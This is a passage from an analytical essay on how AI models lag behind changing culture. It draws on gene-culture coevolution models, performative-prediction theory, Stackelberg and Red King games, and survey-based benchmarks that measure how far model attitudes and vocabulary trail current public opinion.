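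De Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, object that Chater's simulation penalises a wrong bias far more than it rewards a right one. They made the gains and losses equal and calculated the chance that one biased mutant's descendants take over a population of neutral learners. In a population of 500 whose culture changes about every ten generations, the chance is a third of what it would be without cultural change. In a population of 15,000 whose culture changes every two generations, it is about a tenth. Biased learners can still succeed because, once luck has made them common, they push the language towards the variant they find easy, and it then stays there more of the time.

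Strong biases may not be necessary. Smith reports a model by Thompson, Kirby and Smith in which learners combine an inherited bias with the language they hear. A slight bias shared across the population is enough for one variant to take over, because cultural transmission from one generation to the next amplifies the bias. Everyone then hears that variant so often that a stronger bias brings almost no advantage. Weak biases therefore evolve quickly but never become strong. De Boer (2015), in *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations*, adds that large adaptations can still build up in small steps if cultural demands keep increasing. If vocabularies keep growing, for example, selection can keep improving people's capacity to learn words, without favouring any particular word.

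These models show that Chater and colleagues' conclusion was too broad. But in all three, genes influence the language, so none shows genes keeping up with a convention that changes regardless of its speakers' genes. The models also suggest that the slower system can absorb a trend, a slight tendency or a general capacity even when the details change too fast for it to absorb.

### From selection to training

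The moving-target argument is much weaker for training than for natural selection. Selection took 51 generations, or about 1,400 years at 28 years per generation, to fit genes to an unchanging language. Gradient training changes the weights directly, so a single run on recent text can pick up habits only months old.

Absorbing a change that doesn't last also does less harm to a language model than to a genome. In the simulations, a gene favours one variant in every situation, but a language model predicts each word from its context, so the same weights can produce "holp" in imitation medieval prose and "helped" in an email. A new base model also starts from random weights, so it has no inherited bias to undo.

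The argument holds only for the period after training, when culture keeps changing while the model's weights stay fixed. Even with faster training, a trait is worth absorbing as a default only if it outlasts the data delay and then most of the model's time in service.

### What repeated retraining keeps

In the recent theoretical paper *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) uses "stable signal" to mean the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the model. That part need not last long, so the paper doesn't prove that repeated retraining separates lasting patterns from passing ones without any help, although the title may suggest it.

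The paper belongs to the study of performative prediction, which concerns models whose deployment changes the data on which developers later retrain them. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Let *f*\* be the stable signal, such as a video's quality, and *f* the current model's prediction. The average outcome is *af*\* + *bf*, where *a* is the strength of the signal and *b* is the reaction strength, or how far the outcome moves for each unit of change in the prediction. Retraining on these outcomes gives a new prediction:

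*f*(next) = (*af*\* + *bf*) / (1 + δ)

Here δ is a penalty the developer can add to hold predictions down. If *b* lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, repeated retraining converges to *af*\*/(1 + δ − *b*), a multiple of the stable signal, whatever the first model predicted. Suppose a video's clicks depend 90% on its display ranking and 10% on its quality. With no penalty, each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds.

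If the model's influence is positive but too strong for plain retraining to converge, a large enough penalty restores convergence. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also works, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. Either way, the model recovers only the direction of the signal, so it ranks the videos correctly but may predict the wrong watch times.

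Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of human text and text from the previous model. If a fraction *m* of the training data comes from the previous model and human habits stay the same, each round multiplies the gap between model and human text by *m*. Even with 90% machine text, the gap shrinks by a tenth per round. It shrinks more slowly if the developer keeps all earlier data. With equal amounts of new human and machine text in each round, the gap is then roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

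Hardt derives these results mathematically and does not test them on real language models. The language-model results assume that data are unlimited, that the model fits them perfectly, and that every relevant context stays represented. The last assumption could fail for rare expressions, which may disappear from machine-written text.

Hardt also lets the signal change over time. The first model's influence still fades, and the predictions keep changing until the signal settles. A slang word that people coin and use without a model's help is therefore a stable signal in Hardt's sense for as long as it lasts, and retraining will pick it up.

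In the equation, with no penalty and *b* between 0 and 1, a fad of size 1 that lasts a single round raises the next model's prediction by 1, and the effect then falls to *b*, *b*² and so on. A permanent change of the same size eventually raises the prediction by 1/(1 − *b*). The fad's peak effect is therefore 1 − *b* times that of the permanent change, which is 90% when *b* is 0.1 and 10% when *b* is 0.9. Retraining plays down short-lived changes only when feedback from the model is strong, but strong feedback also makes the model slow to learn lasting changes.

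Hardt's theorems support the idea that retraining gradually removes a model's own quirks, provided that people don't adopt them permanently. They give little support to the idea that retraining keeps lasting cultural patterns and loses transient ones. Mixing old text with new does more to favor lasting patterns. If a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each of ten years, a word that was common in only one of those years appears at a tenth of its peak frequency, while a word that was equally common in all ten appears at its full frequency.

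### A slang word and a changing norm

How long a cultural change lasts affects whether a model's weights should hold it. Suppose a slang word becomes common in January and falls out of fashion at the end of December. A developer stops collecting training data at the end of March, releases the model four months later and keeps it in service for a year. The word is current for the first five of those twelve months, so a model that used it by default would sound dated for the other seven.

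The model can still learn the word in training, since the data include three months of its popularity, and knowing it helps the model understand old posts. But the model's use of the word should depend on retrieval and context. People who use the word put it into the model's input, and a web search can show what it currently means. As people drop the word, it appears less often in both inputs and search results.

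American support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, for a total shift of 44 points. If a model's weights matched public opinion at the end of its training data, opinion would move about half a point by the model's release and about two points by its retirement. Those gaps are small compared with the total shift, so successive models could absorb most of the change as it happened.

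Retrieval is also less suited to norms. A norm affects answers to requests that never mention it. For example, a model drafting a wedding toast may assume that the couple are a man and a woman, and nothing in the request would prompt it to search for opinion polls. A system prompt could state the norm, but no developer can list every assumption that follows from it.

Even a long-lasting norm may be a poor default if communities disagree about it. A model that serves many countries gains more from being able to work out which norm applies, as in the simulations where people had to learn two languages. That ability is a stable target for training, as is the ability to pick up a new word from context.

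Nobody knows at the data cutoff how long a change will last. A lasting shift can be too small for a poll to detect in its first year, and a fad can look permanent in its first months. Developers can therefore leave a new trait to retrieval at first, because mistakes there are easy to reverse, and train it in as a default once it has lasted. Christiansen and colleagues' distinction between useful and arbitrary features offers an early clue. A word for a new device has a good chance of lasting as long as people use the device, whereas a new synonym for "good" competes with many words that mean the same thing.

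## Which side leads when the two move at different speeds?

The faster side usually leads in time, meaning that it changes first and the other side follows. The slower side has the better chance of leading by commitment, which means holding a position for so long that the other side adapts to it. If a developer trains a trait into a model only after the trait has lasted in the culture, culture leads in time. A shop that closes at six every evening leads its customers by commitment, since they arrange their shopping around its hours. If their working days get longer and the shop eventually stays open later, the customers have led in time.

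### Culture ahead of genes

The fullest argument that the faster side eventually leads concerns human evolution. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) argue that culture now drives genetic change in humans more than the reverse. They start from the difference in speed, since parents pass on genes two or three decades after their own birth, while a person can pass on information seconds after learning it. They add that people invent things on purpose and solve problems as groups, through institutions such as schools and hospitals.

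Waring and Wood describe two patterns in the evidence. In one, culture changes first and genes follow, as with dairying and lactase persistence. They suggest that human brains tripled in size because larger brains could hold more useful cultural knowledge, and that long lives and menopause may have spread because older people could teach the young. In the other pattern, which they call cultural pre-emption, culture solves a problem before natural selection can. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would have died in difficult births, which slightly weakens selection against the genes that make birth difficult. *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the University of Maine's summary of a later paper by the same researchers, adds eyeglasses as an example.

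Cultural pre-emption means the faster side can change without the slower side ever following. Fermented milk may have pre-empted genetic change in Armenia, and system prompts and web searches can pre-empt changes to model weights.

Other researchers have argued that genes limit culture. Waring and Wood quote the biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson, who wrote that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". The best evidence for this view is that early stone tools barely changed for nearly two million years, probably because their makers lacked the mental capacity for more complex culture. Early humans may also have been unable to pronounce "f" and "v" because of the way their teeth met. Waring and Wood accept these cases but think such limits have weakened over time.

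Their review makes a good case that culture often changed first. It is less convincing on how often culture decided the outcome, because it collects examples instead of counting cases, and its account of brain size relies heavily on theoretical models. *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2010) was more cautious, saying that theory and "some evidence" pointed to profound effects in the deeper human past. The stone tools also show that a side that changes very slowly can still restrict what the faster side does.

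Whether people or AI models change first depends on the trait. People can move first on slang, and developers can move first on political attitudes. The other side may not follow, so comparing the timing only shows which side could lead.

### Why the slower side can lead

Game theorists model leading by commitment as a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the followers choose theirs after seeing it. A follower's best response is the choice with the best outcome for it, given what the leader has done. A leader who anticipates these responses picks the strategy that will work best for itself, and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives the example of an online platform whose new features influence what its users do.

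*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) applies the game to organisations that use a predictive model to judge people. People can change their behaviour to get a better judgement, as when loan applicants open several credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier research assumed that the organisation always leads and that people respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn gradually and showed that which side leads depends on how often each one updates.

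Let θ be the organisation's model and μ a summary of how people behave. The organisation's loss is *L*(μ, θ), and the people's loss is *R*(μ, θ). Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. The slower side updates once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then updates τ times before the next epoch. They call an organisation proactive if it updates less often than the people it judges, and reactive if it updates more often.

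The paper's main theorem implies that the slower side becomes the leader. The process converges to the equilibrium in which the organisation leads if the organisation is proactive, and to the one in which the people lead if it is reactive.

Suppose the organisation changes its model more slowly than people change their behaviour. During each epoch, people can try many things against a fixed model, and by the end they have settled on their best response, μ_BR(θ). The organisation's loss is then *L*(μ_BR(θ), θ), which depends only on its choice of θ. It can try slightly different models over many epochs, compare the results and move towards the best one. The faster side can't do this because it has to respond to the slower side's current position. If the organisation is the faster side, the roles are reversed, and people can look for the behaviour that leads to the model most favourable to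 them.

Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter to illustrate how the slower side leads. If an email company keeps the same filter for many months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past that filter. The company leads, and should choose a filter that will still work after the spammers have adapted. If the company instead retrains its filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead. A message that gets past the current filter may not get past the next one, so they should choose messages that will do well after the company retrains the filter.

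The paper also describes a real case in which researchers observed drivers for a ride-hailing platform switching off their apps together. The pricing algorithm quickly raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then came back online.

### When both sides prefer that people lead

Zrnic and colleagues found standard prediction problems in which both the organisation and the people it makes predictions about do better when the people lead. In their linear regression example, a model predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift those features by up to *B* to get the highest prediction possible.

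Suppose *B* is 2 and the true effect of the features on the outcome has size 1. If the organisation leads, people shift their features by the full 2. The organisation anticipates this and gives the features much less weight. People's average prediction rises by 0.4, and the organisation's loss is 0.4 above the unavoidable minimum. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because the organisation would give their features even less weight if they shifted further. Their average prediction rises by 0.5, and the organisation's loss falls to 0.25 above the minimum. Both sides do better, and people spend less effort on manipulation. If *B* is 1 or less, it makes no difference who leads.

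The same holds for logistic regression, a method for sorting cases into two classes. In this example, people in the negative class try to look positive, but their true class stays the same. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when people lead, and that in some settings both do strictly better. They simulated 50,000 epochs with 200 fast updates in each. When people could shift by up to 2 and the positive class made up 10% or 50% of cases, both sides had lower losses if people led. When the positive class made up 90%, or when people could shift by only 1, the equilibrium was the same whichever side led.

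Leading helps only if the two sides share some interest in the outcome. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a follower never does worse than a leader, because the follower can respond to a move it has already seen.

### The Red King effect

Biologists have found a similar advantage for the slower side when two species cooperate. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann find that the species that evolves more slowly can end up with more of the benefit. In arms races, by contrast, the faster species does better. Biologists call these races the Red Queen, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

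In *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) restate the game with numbers. Individuals from two populations meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. If at least one is generous, both receive a benefit worth 2. Generosity costs 1, and the two share that cost if both are generous.

| | Population 2 generous | Population 2 selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1 generous** | 1.5 each | 1 for population 1, 2 for population 2 |
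| **Population 1 selfish** | 2 for population 1, 1 for population 2 | 0 each |

Let *x* and *y* be the generous shares of populations 1 and 2, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the speeds at which they evolve. Whichever behaviour earns more becomes more common:

d*x*/d*t* = *r*₁*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 1.5*y*)

d*y*/d*t* = *r*₂*y*(1 − *y*)(1 − 1.5*x*)

Generosity is therefore the better strategy in one population as long as less than two thirds of the other is generous, and selfishness is better above that share. The process ends with one population entirely generous and the other entirely selfish.

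Suppose both populations start mostly selfish. Generosity does better than selfishness in both, so both become more generous, but the faster one passes two thirds generous first. From then on, selfishness does better in the slower population, which ends up with 2 per meeting while the faster one gets 1. If both populations start more than two thirds generous, the faster one becomes selfish first and gets the better deal. More starting points favour the slower population, so it has the advantage overall. If the faster population adjusts almost instantly, the slower one gets the better deal whenever its generous share starts below two thirds. That covers two thirds of all starting points, compared with half when the speeds are equal.

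Realistic starting conditions may favour the slower species even more. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains that a species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so many of its members come from selfish populations. When two selfish individuals meet, the outcome favours the slower species. Lachmann compares this effect to a finding in economics that a bargainer sometimes does better with "one's hands tied".

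Speed changes which starting points lead to each final outcome in this game, but not which outcomes are possible. *From friend to foe and back* finds the same in a model of hosts and partners whose relationship can become either helpful or harmful. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) finds a more extreme division in a different cooperation game, where the fast species becomes highly cooperative and the slow one gives little in return.

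Damore and Gore, in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, connect the Red King effect to Stackelberg games. In their model, each host interacts with its own group of symbionts, the smaller organisms that live with it. If the symbionts evolve much faster, the outcome is the same as if the host moved first in a game. Moving first helps the host if the two species benefit each other and harms it if they are in conflict, which agrees with the result for zero-sum games.

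### What kind of slowness helps?

A population can evolve slowly because it is small, its generations are long, its mutations are rare, or selection on it is weak. The original model combined these causes into a single speed. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) separated them and added chance and mutation, so populations can occasionally leave an outcome after reaching it.

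The table below shows which population does better when the two differ in only one respect. Veller and colleagues use *k* for what each individual receives when both are generous, which is 1.5 in the game above.

| Why one population is faster | *k* = 1.5, short run | *k* = 1.5, long run | *k* = 0.5, short run | *k* = 0.5, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Slower | Neither | Faster | Neither |
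| More mutation | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Stronger selection | Slower | Faster | Faster | Slower |
| Larger population | Slower | Faster | Faster | Slower |

Generation time and mutation rate have no long-run effect. The population that changes more often is usually the one that gives in, but it also more often abandons an arrangement it has accepted, and the two effects cancel.

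Selection strength does have a lasting effect. To escape a bad deal, a population has to pass through a temporarily worse state. When *k* is low, both populations are usually selfish in that state and get nothing. A population under weak selection is under less pressure to change, so it can stay selfish until the other becomes generous. When *k* is high, the usual route is for the population with the better deal to become generous, which loses it only half a point. Weak selection makes it more likely to give up its advantage in this way. With 100 individuals in each population and *k* at 1.5, raising one population's selection strength only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16, increases the ratio of time it spends with the better deal to time with the worse one by 35%.

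However, the populations may never reach the long run. In populations of 50, it began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. In large populations under strong selection, the wait grows exponentially, so in practice the populations keep the first arrangement they reach. The original Red King result still holds in those conditions, but only if *k* is high enough.

The advantage also depends on how many individuals interact at once. Gokhale and Traulsen extended the game from two players to 20, with one generous player still enough to produce the benefit for everyone. In the larger game, a player does better by being selfish unless almost everyone else is selfish too, and the threshold falls from 67% generous to 6.3%. Most starting points are above this lower threshold, so they lead to the outcome that favours the faster population.

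Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards for joint effort and the number of partners on each side can restore the slower side's advantage. The reward grows with the number of generous players and, if large enough, raises the threshold above one half again. When one slow host deals with many fast symbionts, the host tends to do better, but when several hosts deal with many symbionts, the symbionts tend to do better. Even when both species evolve at the same speed, the one with fewer participants gets more.

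### Can a language model lead by commitment?

A deployed language model meets the basic requirement for leading by commitment, because its weights stay fixed while people learn how to use it. Suppose a user's request is unclear. The user can write a more detailed prompt, or the model can ask questions first, which uses the developer's computing time. As in the bargaining game, the result is poor if neither happens, and some effort is wasted if both do. Users can't change the model's weights to make it more likely to ask questions, so until the next release, those who want good answers learn to write longer prompts. The developer may then see few complaints and leave the model as it is.

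Laws, grammar and most attitudes change more slowly than AI models. This slowness acts as a commitment that lets people lead, because developers fit their models to the existing law and grammar.

The theorem of Zrnic and colleagues applies only loosely to either case. It assumes that people learn well enough for their average loss to approach that of the best single strategy they could have chosen. Spammers come close to this, and job applicants who face automated screening have good reason to try. Most chatbot users just want an answer. They may pick up a model's phrases without noticing, and culture would then adapt to the model, but the result need not be the theorem's equilibrium or suit anyone. Researchers would have to measure whether people's language follows model versions at all.

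The theorem also assumes that people make one joint choice. Drivers in one city can coordinate, but a single writer contributes almost nothing to a training set of trillions of tokens, so they have little reason to write with the next model in mind. When people lead AI developers by commitment, they mostly do so without planning to, through habit and slow institutions.

The short time between releases is a further obstacle. The proof assumes that the faster side makes many updates for each update by the slower side, and the simulations used 100 or 200. OpenAI's leading models have come out about every 67 days, so a person who adjusts their prompts every day could make about 67 changes between releases, while someone who reconsiders them once a week could make nine or ten. Zrnic and colleagues do show that a moderate, fixed number of updates can be enough if the organisation is the slower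 side and people steadily improve on what they learned before. Chatbot users do carry habits from one version to the next, but that proof also assumes that the organisation's changes get smaller and smaller, and a new model release can be a bigger change than the last.

If a model's behaviour stays the same for a time *t* and people respond at a steady proportional rate λ, they complete a share 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of their response. Their adjustment time, 1/λ, is how long they take to complete about 63% of it. The table compares three values of *t*: the 20 days between Google's last two Flash releases, OpenAI's 67 days, and 20 months, a plausible lifetime for a base model.

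| Adjustment time | 20 days | 67 days | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2 months | 28% | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 1 year | 5% | 17% | 81% |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 2% | 15% |

A single model version can lead on prompting habits, which people can change within weeks, but has little chance of leading on anything that takes people years to change. The relevant period, however, is how long the model's behaviour lasts, which can be longer than the time between releases if the behaviour comes from the base model or customers stay on an old version. Continual learning could shorten this period, so that the model changes faster than people on more traits.

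Veller and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat slow releases as a source of power in themselves. The release interval is the closest counterpart to generation time, which had no long-run effect in their model. Selection strength corresponds better to how much a developer loses when its model doesn't suit its users. A company can keep an unpopular habit in its models through many releases if its customers stay anyway, but it will try to remove the habit in the next release if they are leaving. The long-run results require thousands of generations, far more than the number of releases AI developers have made, so the short-run results, in which starting points matter, are probably the better guide.

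Competition weakens commitment because people who dislike a model's behaviour can switch to another model instead of adapting. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that a single slow host did better than several hosts did. Their hosts did not compete for customers, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that one dominant chatbot would have more power to lead by commitment than several rivals.

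Switching models doesn't help, however, if they all have the same tendency. Developers train on much of the same web text and use similar post-training methods, so their models can share a style or an assumption that no developer chose. If such a tendency persists from version to version, people have a long time to adapt to it. It can then lead by commitment even though developers replace each version within months.

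## How far behind culture does a model fall between releases?

Mismatch is the distance between the culture a model reflects and the culture in which people use it. It grows between releases because culture keeps changing while the model's weights stay the same. For a trait that changes steadily in one direction, a short calculation gives the average mismatch.

### A formula for mismatch

Suppose the share of the public holding some view rises by *v* points a year. The training text has an average age of *A*, measured back from the newest text, and the newest text is already *D* old when the model comes out. If training makes the model reproduce the average of its corpus, then on release day the model reflects opinion as it stood *A* + *D* earlier. It is therefore *v*(*A* + *D*) points behind. After a further time *s* it is *v*(*A* + *D* + *s*) points behind, and the average over a release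 interval is

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *v*(*A* + *D* + *s*) d*s* = *v*(*A* + *D* + *T*/2)

The formula assumes that the trait changes at a constant speed, that the model has no influence on it, and that post-training doesn't change the model's position. It also assumes that everyone switches to the new version on release day, and that each release's training data is newer than the previous release's by *T*. The last two assumptions often fail. For a customer who stays on one version for a time *S*, the formula should use *S*/2 instead of *T*/2. A release that reuses an old data cutoff doesn't bring the model closer to current opinion, so for traits learned in pretraining, *T* should be the time between releases with newer data.

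Take an attitude that moves 2 points a year and a data delay of 9 months. The table shows the average mismatch in points.

| Release interval (T) | Corpus age 0 | Corpus age 2.5 years | Corpus age 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 months | 1.7 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

Releasing every 2 months instead of every 12 reduces the mismatch by about 0.8 points in each column. This is a third of the mismatch if all the text is new, but only 7% if the text is five years old on average. Making the corpus five months younger would have the same effect, so in this calculation old data can matter more than infrequent releases. Leading models currently have a release interval of roughly two months and a data delay of roughly four. With those values, a five-year-old corpus would put a model 65 months behind on average, and only one of those months would come from waiting for the next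 release.

### How old is the training text?

Most developers don't publish the average age of their training data, but a few open models give an idea of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model pretrained mostly on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, drawn from 104 crawls made between mid-2013 and late 2024. If every year had supplied the same amount of text, the average crawl date would be nearly six years before the newest one. The real mix is uneven, and a page crawled in 2024 may have been online for a decade.

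In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how old copies of web pages in training data affect a model. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and checked which month's text a model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models predicted the mid-2019 versions best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data predated 2023, because new web crawls contain many old copies of pages and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

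Repetition can also have the opposite effect. The knowledge of models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, closely matched that month. All these models are now old, and developers may have become better at filtering, but the study shows that a model's cutoff can be years later than the period it knows best.

Old web text also differs noticeably from new. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the text in a single corpus changes over the years about as much as two well-known corpora, DCLM and Nemotron, differ from each other.

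None of this proves that a model averages the attitudes in its corpus. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) says training data probably mix attitudes from many years. But a language model also uses context, and could learn that people answered a question differently in 1995 and 2020. Researchers have recently begun to test whether models learn such differences.

### Testing models against decades of surveys

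*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. It draws on the World Values Survey, from 1995 to 2022, and the International Social Survey Programme, from 1985 to 2022, each of which repeats its questions in many countries. The 408 questions used cover subjects such as religion, gender roles, trust and the environment. Each test item pairs older and newer survey results for the same question in the same country, which gives 10,360 pairs from 72 countries.

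The researchers asked six models to estimate what percentage of people chose each answer in each year. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen. To separate errors about a country from errors about change over time, they kept only the three quarters of question–country combinations on which a model's undated estimate came closest to the survey results from some year.

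They measured change with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into another. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, when everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. For example, the share of Bangladeshis who thought army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, while "very good" rose from 1.0% to 13.1%. Adding up the shares from the "very good" end gives running totals that differ between the two years by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points at the first three answers. Dividing the sum of these differences by the three steps on the scale gives a distance of about 0.25. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so comparing only the most common answers would have missed the change.

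The human shift is the distance between the two surveys, and the model shift is the distance between a model's two estimates. Dividing the model shift by the human shift shows how much of the change the model captured. The researchers also compared the direction of change in the surveys' running totals with that in the estimates' running totals, scoring 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the range across the six models.

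| Human shift | Same estimate for both years | Median share of change captured, if the estimate moved | Median direction score, if the estimate moved | Both estimates within 0.10 of the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.03–0.10) | 16–56% | 60–95% | 0.21–0.50 | 44–66% |
| Strong (0.10–0.20) | 12–46% | 38–50% | 0.71–0.88 | 23–37% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10–33% | 26–40% | 0.84–0.92 | 10–20% |

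The models usually got the direction of large changes right but greatly underestimated their size. In about a third of the pairs where opinion had stayed the same, a model's two estimates still differed by more than 0.03, roughly the variation expected from survey sampling alone.

Whether estimates moved in the right direction depended heavily on the topic. For strong or very strong shifts, the estimates that moved went the right way 94% of the time on questions about family, but only about half the time, no better than chance, on questions about democracy, social inequality and work.

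When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46–48% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show lag, because many questions had three or more survey years to match. For Llama, the only model Saha and colleagues checked against chance, the newest year was the closest match 55% of the time when there were two surveys and 36% when there were more, compared with 50% and 31% for a year picked at random. The result is better evidence that models blur years together than that they reflect any particular past year.

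### How many years behind?

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) measured the delay in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on ten World Values Survey measures from 40 countries, collected from about 1999 to 2023. They combined the answers into two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality. They used these scales to plot each country, and each model's estimate of it, as points on a map.

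Without a year in the prompt, the models placed countries fairly accurately, at 0.15 to 0.24 units from their positions in the latest survey. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The researchers then found which survey each estimate matched best, leaving out four countries that had barely changed. The best match was older than the latest survey by an average of 7.0 years for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

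These figures are close to the lag of about six years that the formula gives for a five-year-old corpus, but the agreement may be a coincidence. No estimate can match a survey later than the latest one, so random error always adds to the measured lag. With three or four surveys per country, choosing one at random would put a model about 1.2 surveys behind. The four models were 0.7 to 1.0 surveys behind, which is only a little better than chance. The measure can also understate the lag, because it leaves out any change since the latest survey, which in some countries took place in 2017.

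*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three waves of the World Values Survey on 75 shared questions, and both models fitted the latest wave best. They suggest that raters pull models towards current opinion during post-training, and that more online text is available from recent years. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make the real lag shorter than the formula predicts. However, the comparison covered only countries whose opinions the models matched about as well as the world average does.

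The two studies are compatible, because Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest survey fitted every model best when they averaged distances over all countries. They found the lag when they looked at each country separately. The latest survey was the best match for only 36% of countries with Claude and about 57% with Gemini and Qwen.

### New words

Models' vocabulary can also be out of date. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words and phrases that had entered Korean news since 2020. One is *hokangseu*, a blend of "hotel" and "vacance" that means a holiday in a local hotel. The models had to fill gaps in sentences with the right new word, identify the words behind a blend, sort new words by subject, and write definitions. Average scores on most tasks were between 30 and 50 out of 100.

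Most of these models came out between 2024 and 2026, after many of the words had appeared, so the researchers conclude that the knowledge cutoff can't be the only cause. New words are rare even in recent text, and a model may need to see a word many times before it can use it. A later cutoff helps little if the word is still uncommon. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats a trait as learned once it is in the data.

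### Lag or choice?

A model can differ from current culture without being out of date, because developers sometimes design it to differ from the public. For example, a model that follows a rule to treat both sides of a political dispute alike won't resemble partisans from any year.

Such choices can hide lag as well as add to the gap. Let *c* be the distance that post-training moves a model in the direction in which the public is also moving. The model's average position relative to the public is then

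*c* − *v*(*A* + *D* + *T*/2)

With a lag of 12.5 points and a *c* of 10, the model appears only 2.5 points behind. If the public then stops changing, the lag disappears as newer data come in, and the model ends up 10 points ahead.

Some of the map results look like an offset of this kind. Most of the countries had moved towards self-expression, so a model that was only out of date should place them too low on that scale, but Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them too high. The cause could be a deliberate choice, raters' preferences, the kind of people who write online, or real change since the last survey.

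*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and finds that their moral profiles differ by developer and move further from the human baseline as the models become more capable. If lag caused this gap, it should shrink with capability, because more capable models are usually newer and have newer data. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that several studies found left-libertarian leanings in major chat models. It also describes work in which political answers became statistically random after researchers corrected for models' tendency to favour certain answer positions, so some reported leanings may come from the questionnaire.

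Comparing versions with the same data cutoff, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, is a cleaner test because newer text can't explain a difference in their attitudes. Newer data would reduce a lag but wouldn't remove a deliberate difference. Whether such a difference is justified is a separate question.

### Can developers reduce the lag?

Under the formula, younger data reduces the average mismatch. If half of a corpus came from the last few weeks and the rest had an average age of five years, the corpus age would be two and a half years. The average mismatch in the two-month example would then fall from 11.7 points to 6.7.

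Training on newer text has drawbacks. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained small models on 114 monthly web crawls from 2013 to 2024, adding one month at a time. Models trained only on the newest month at each step forgot much of what they had learned from earlier ones. Splitting each month's training equally between new and old text largely prevented this. Old text helped with mathematics questions and with NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s, but made models worse at PyTorch, a library released in 2016. The best corpus age therefore depends on how fast a subject changes, though the study did not measure attitudes. Recent web text also contains much more AI writing than older text, according to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, so a newer corpus may reflect earlier models more and people less.

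Adding the date to a prompt is easy but has little effect. In ChronoCulture, naming the newer year made estimates very slightly worse on average for all six models. Naming the older year helped five of the six models slightly when opinion had changed strongly. It helped all six when opinion had changed very strongly, but only by 0.03 to 0.05. On the map, naming the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01 for every model. A date specifies which period the user means, but it doesn't supply information about what people thought then.

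Retrieval can supply that missing information. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who told models to answer as a person from a given country would and gave them five examples of real survey results from that country. For China, the average match with public opinion rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Recent polls might correct for changes in opinion over time in the same way, at least when someone asks about opinion directly. However, searching for documents by period is hard. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) found that fewer than 2.5% of documents in its Wikipedia snapshots mention the year of the snapshot, so it trained its search software to recognise a period from the content.

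### Is some lag desirable?

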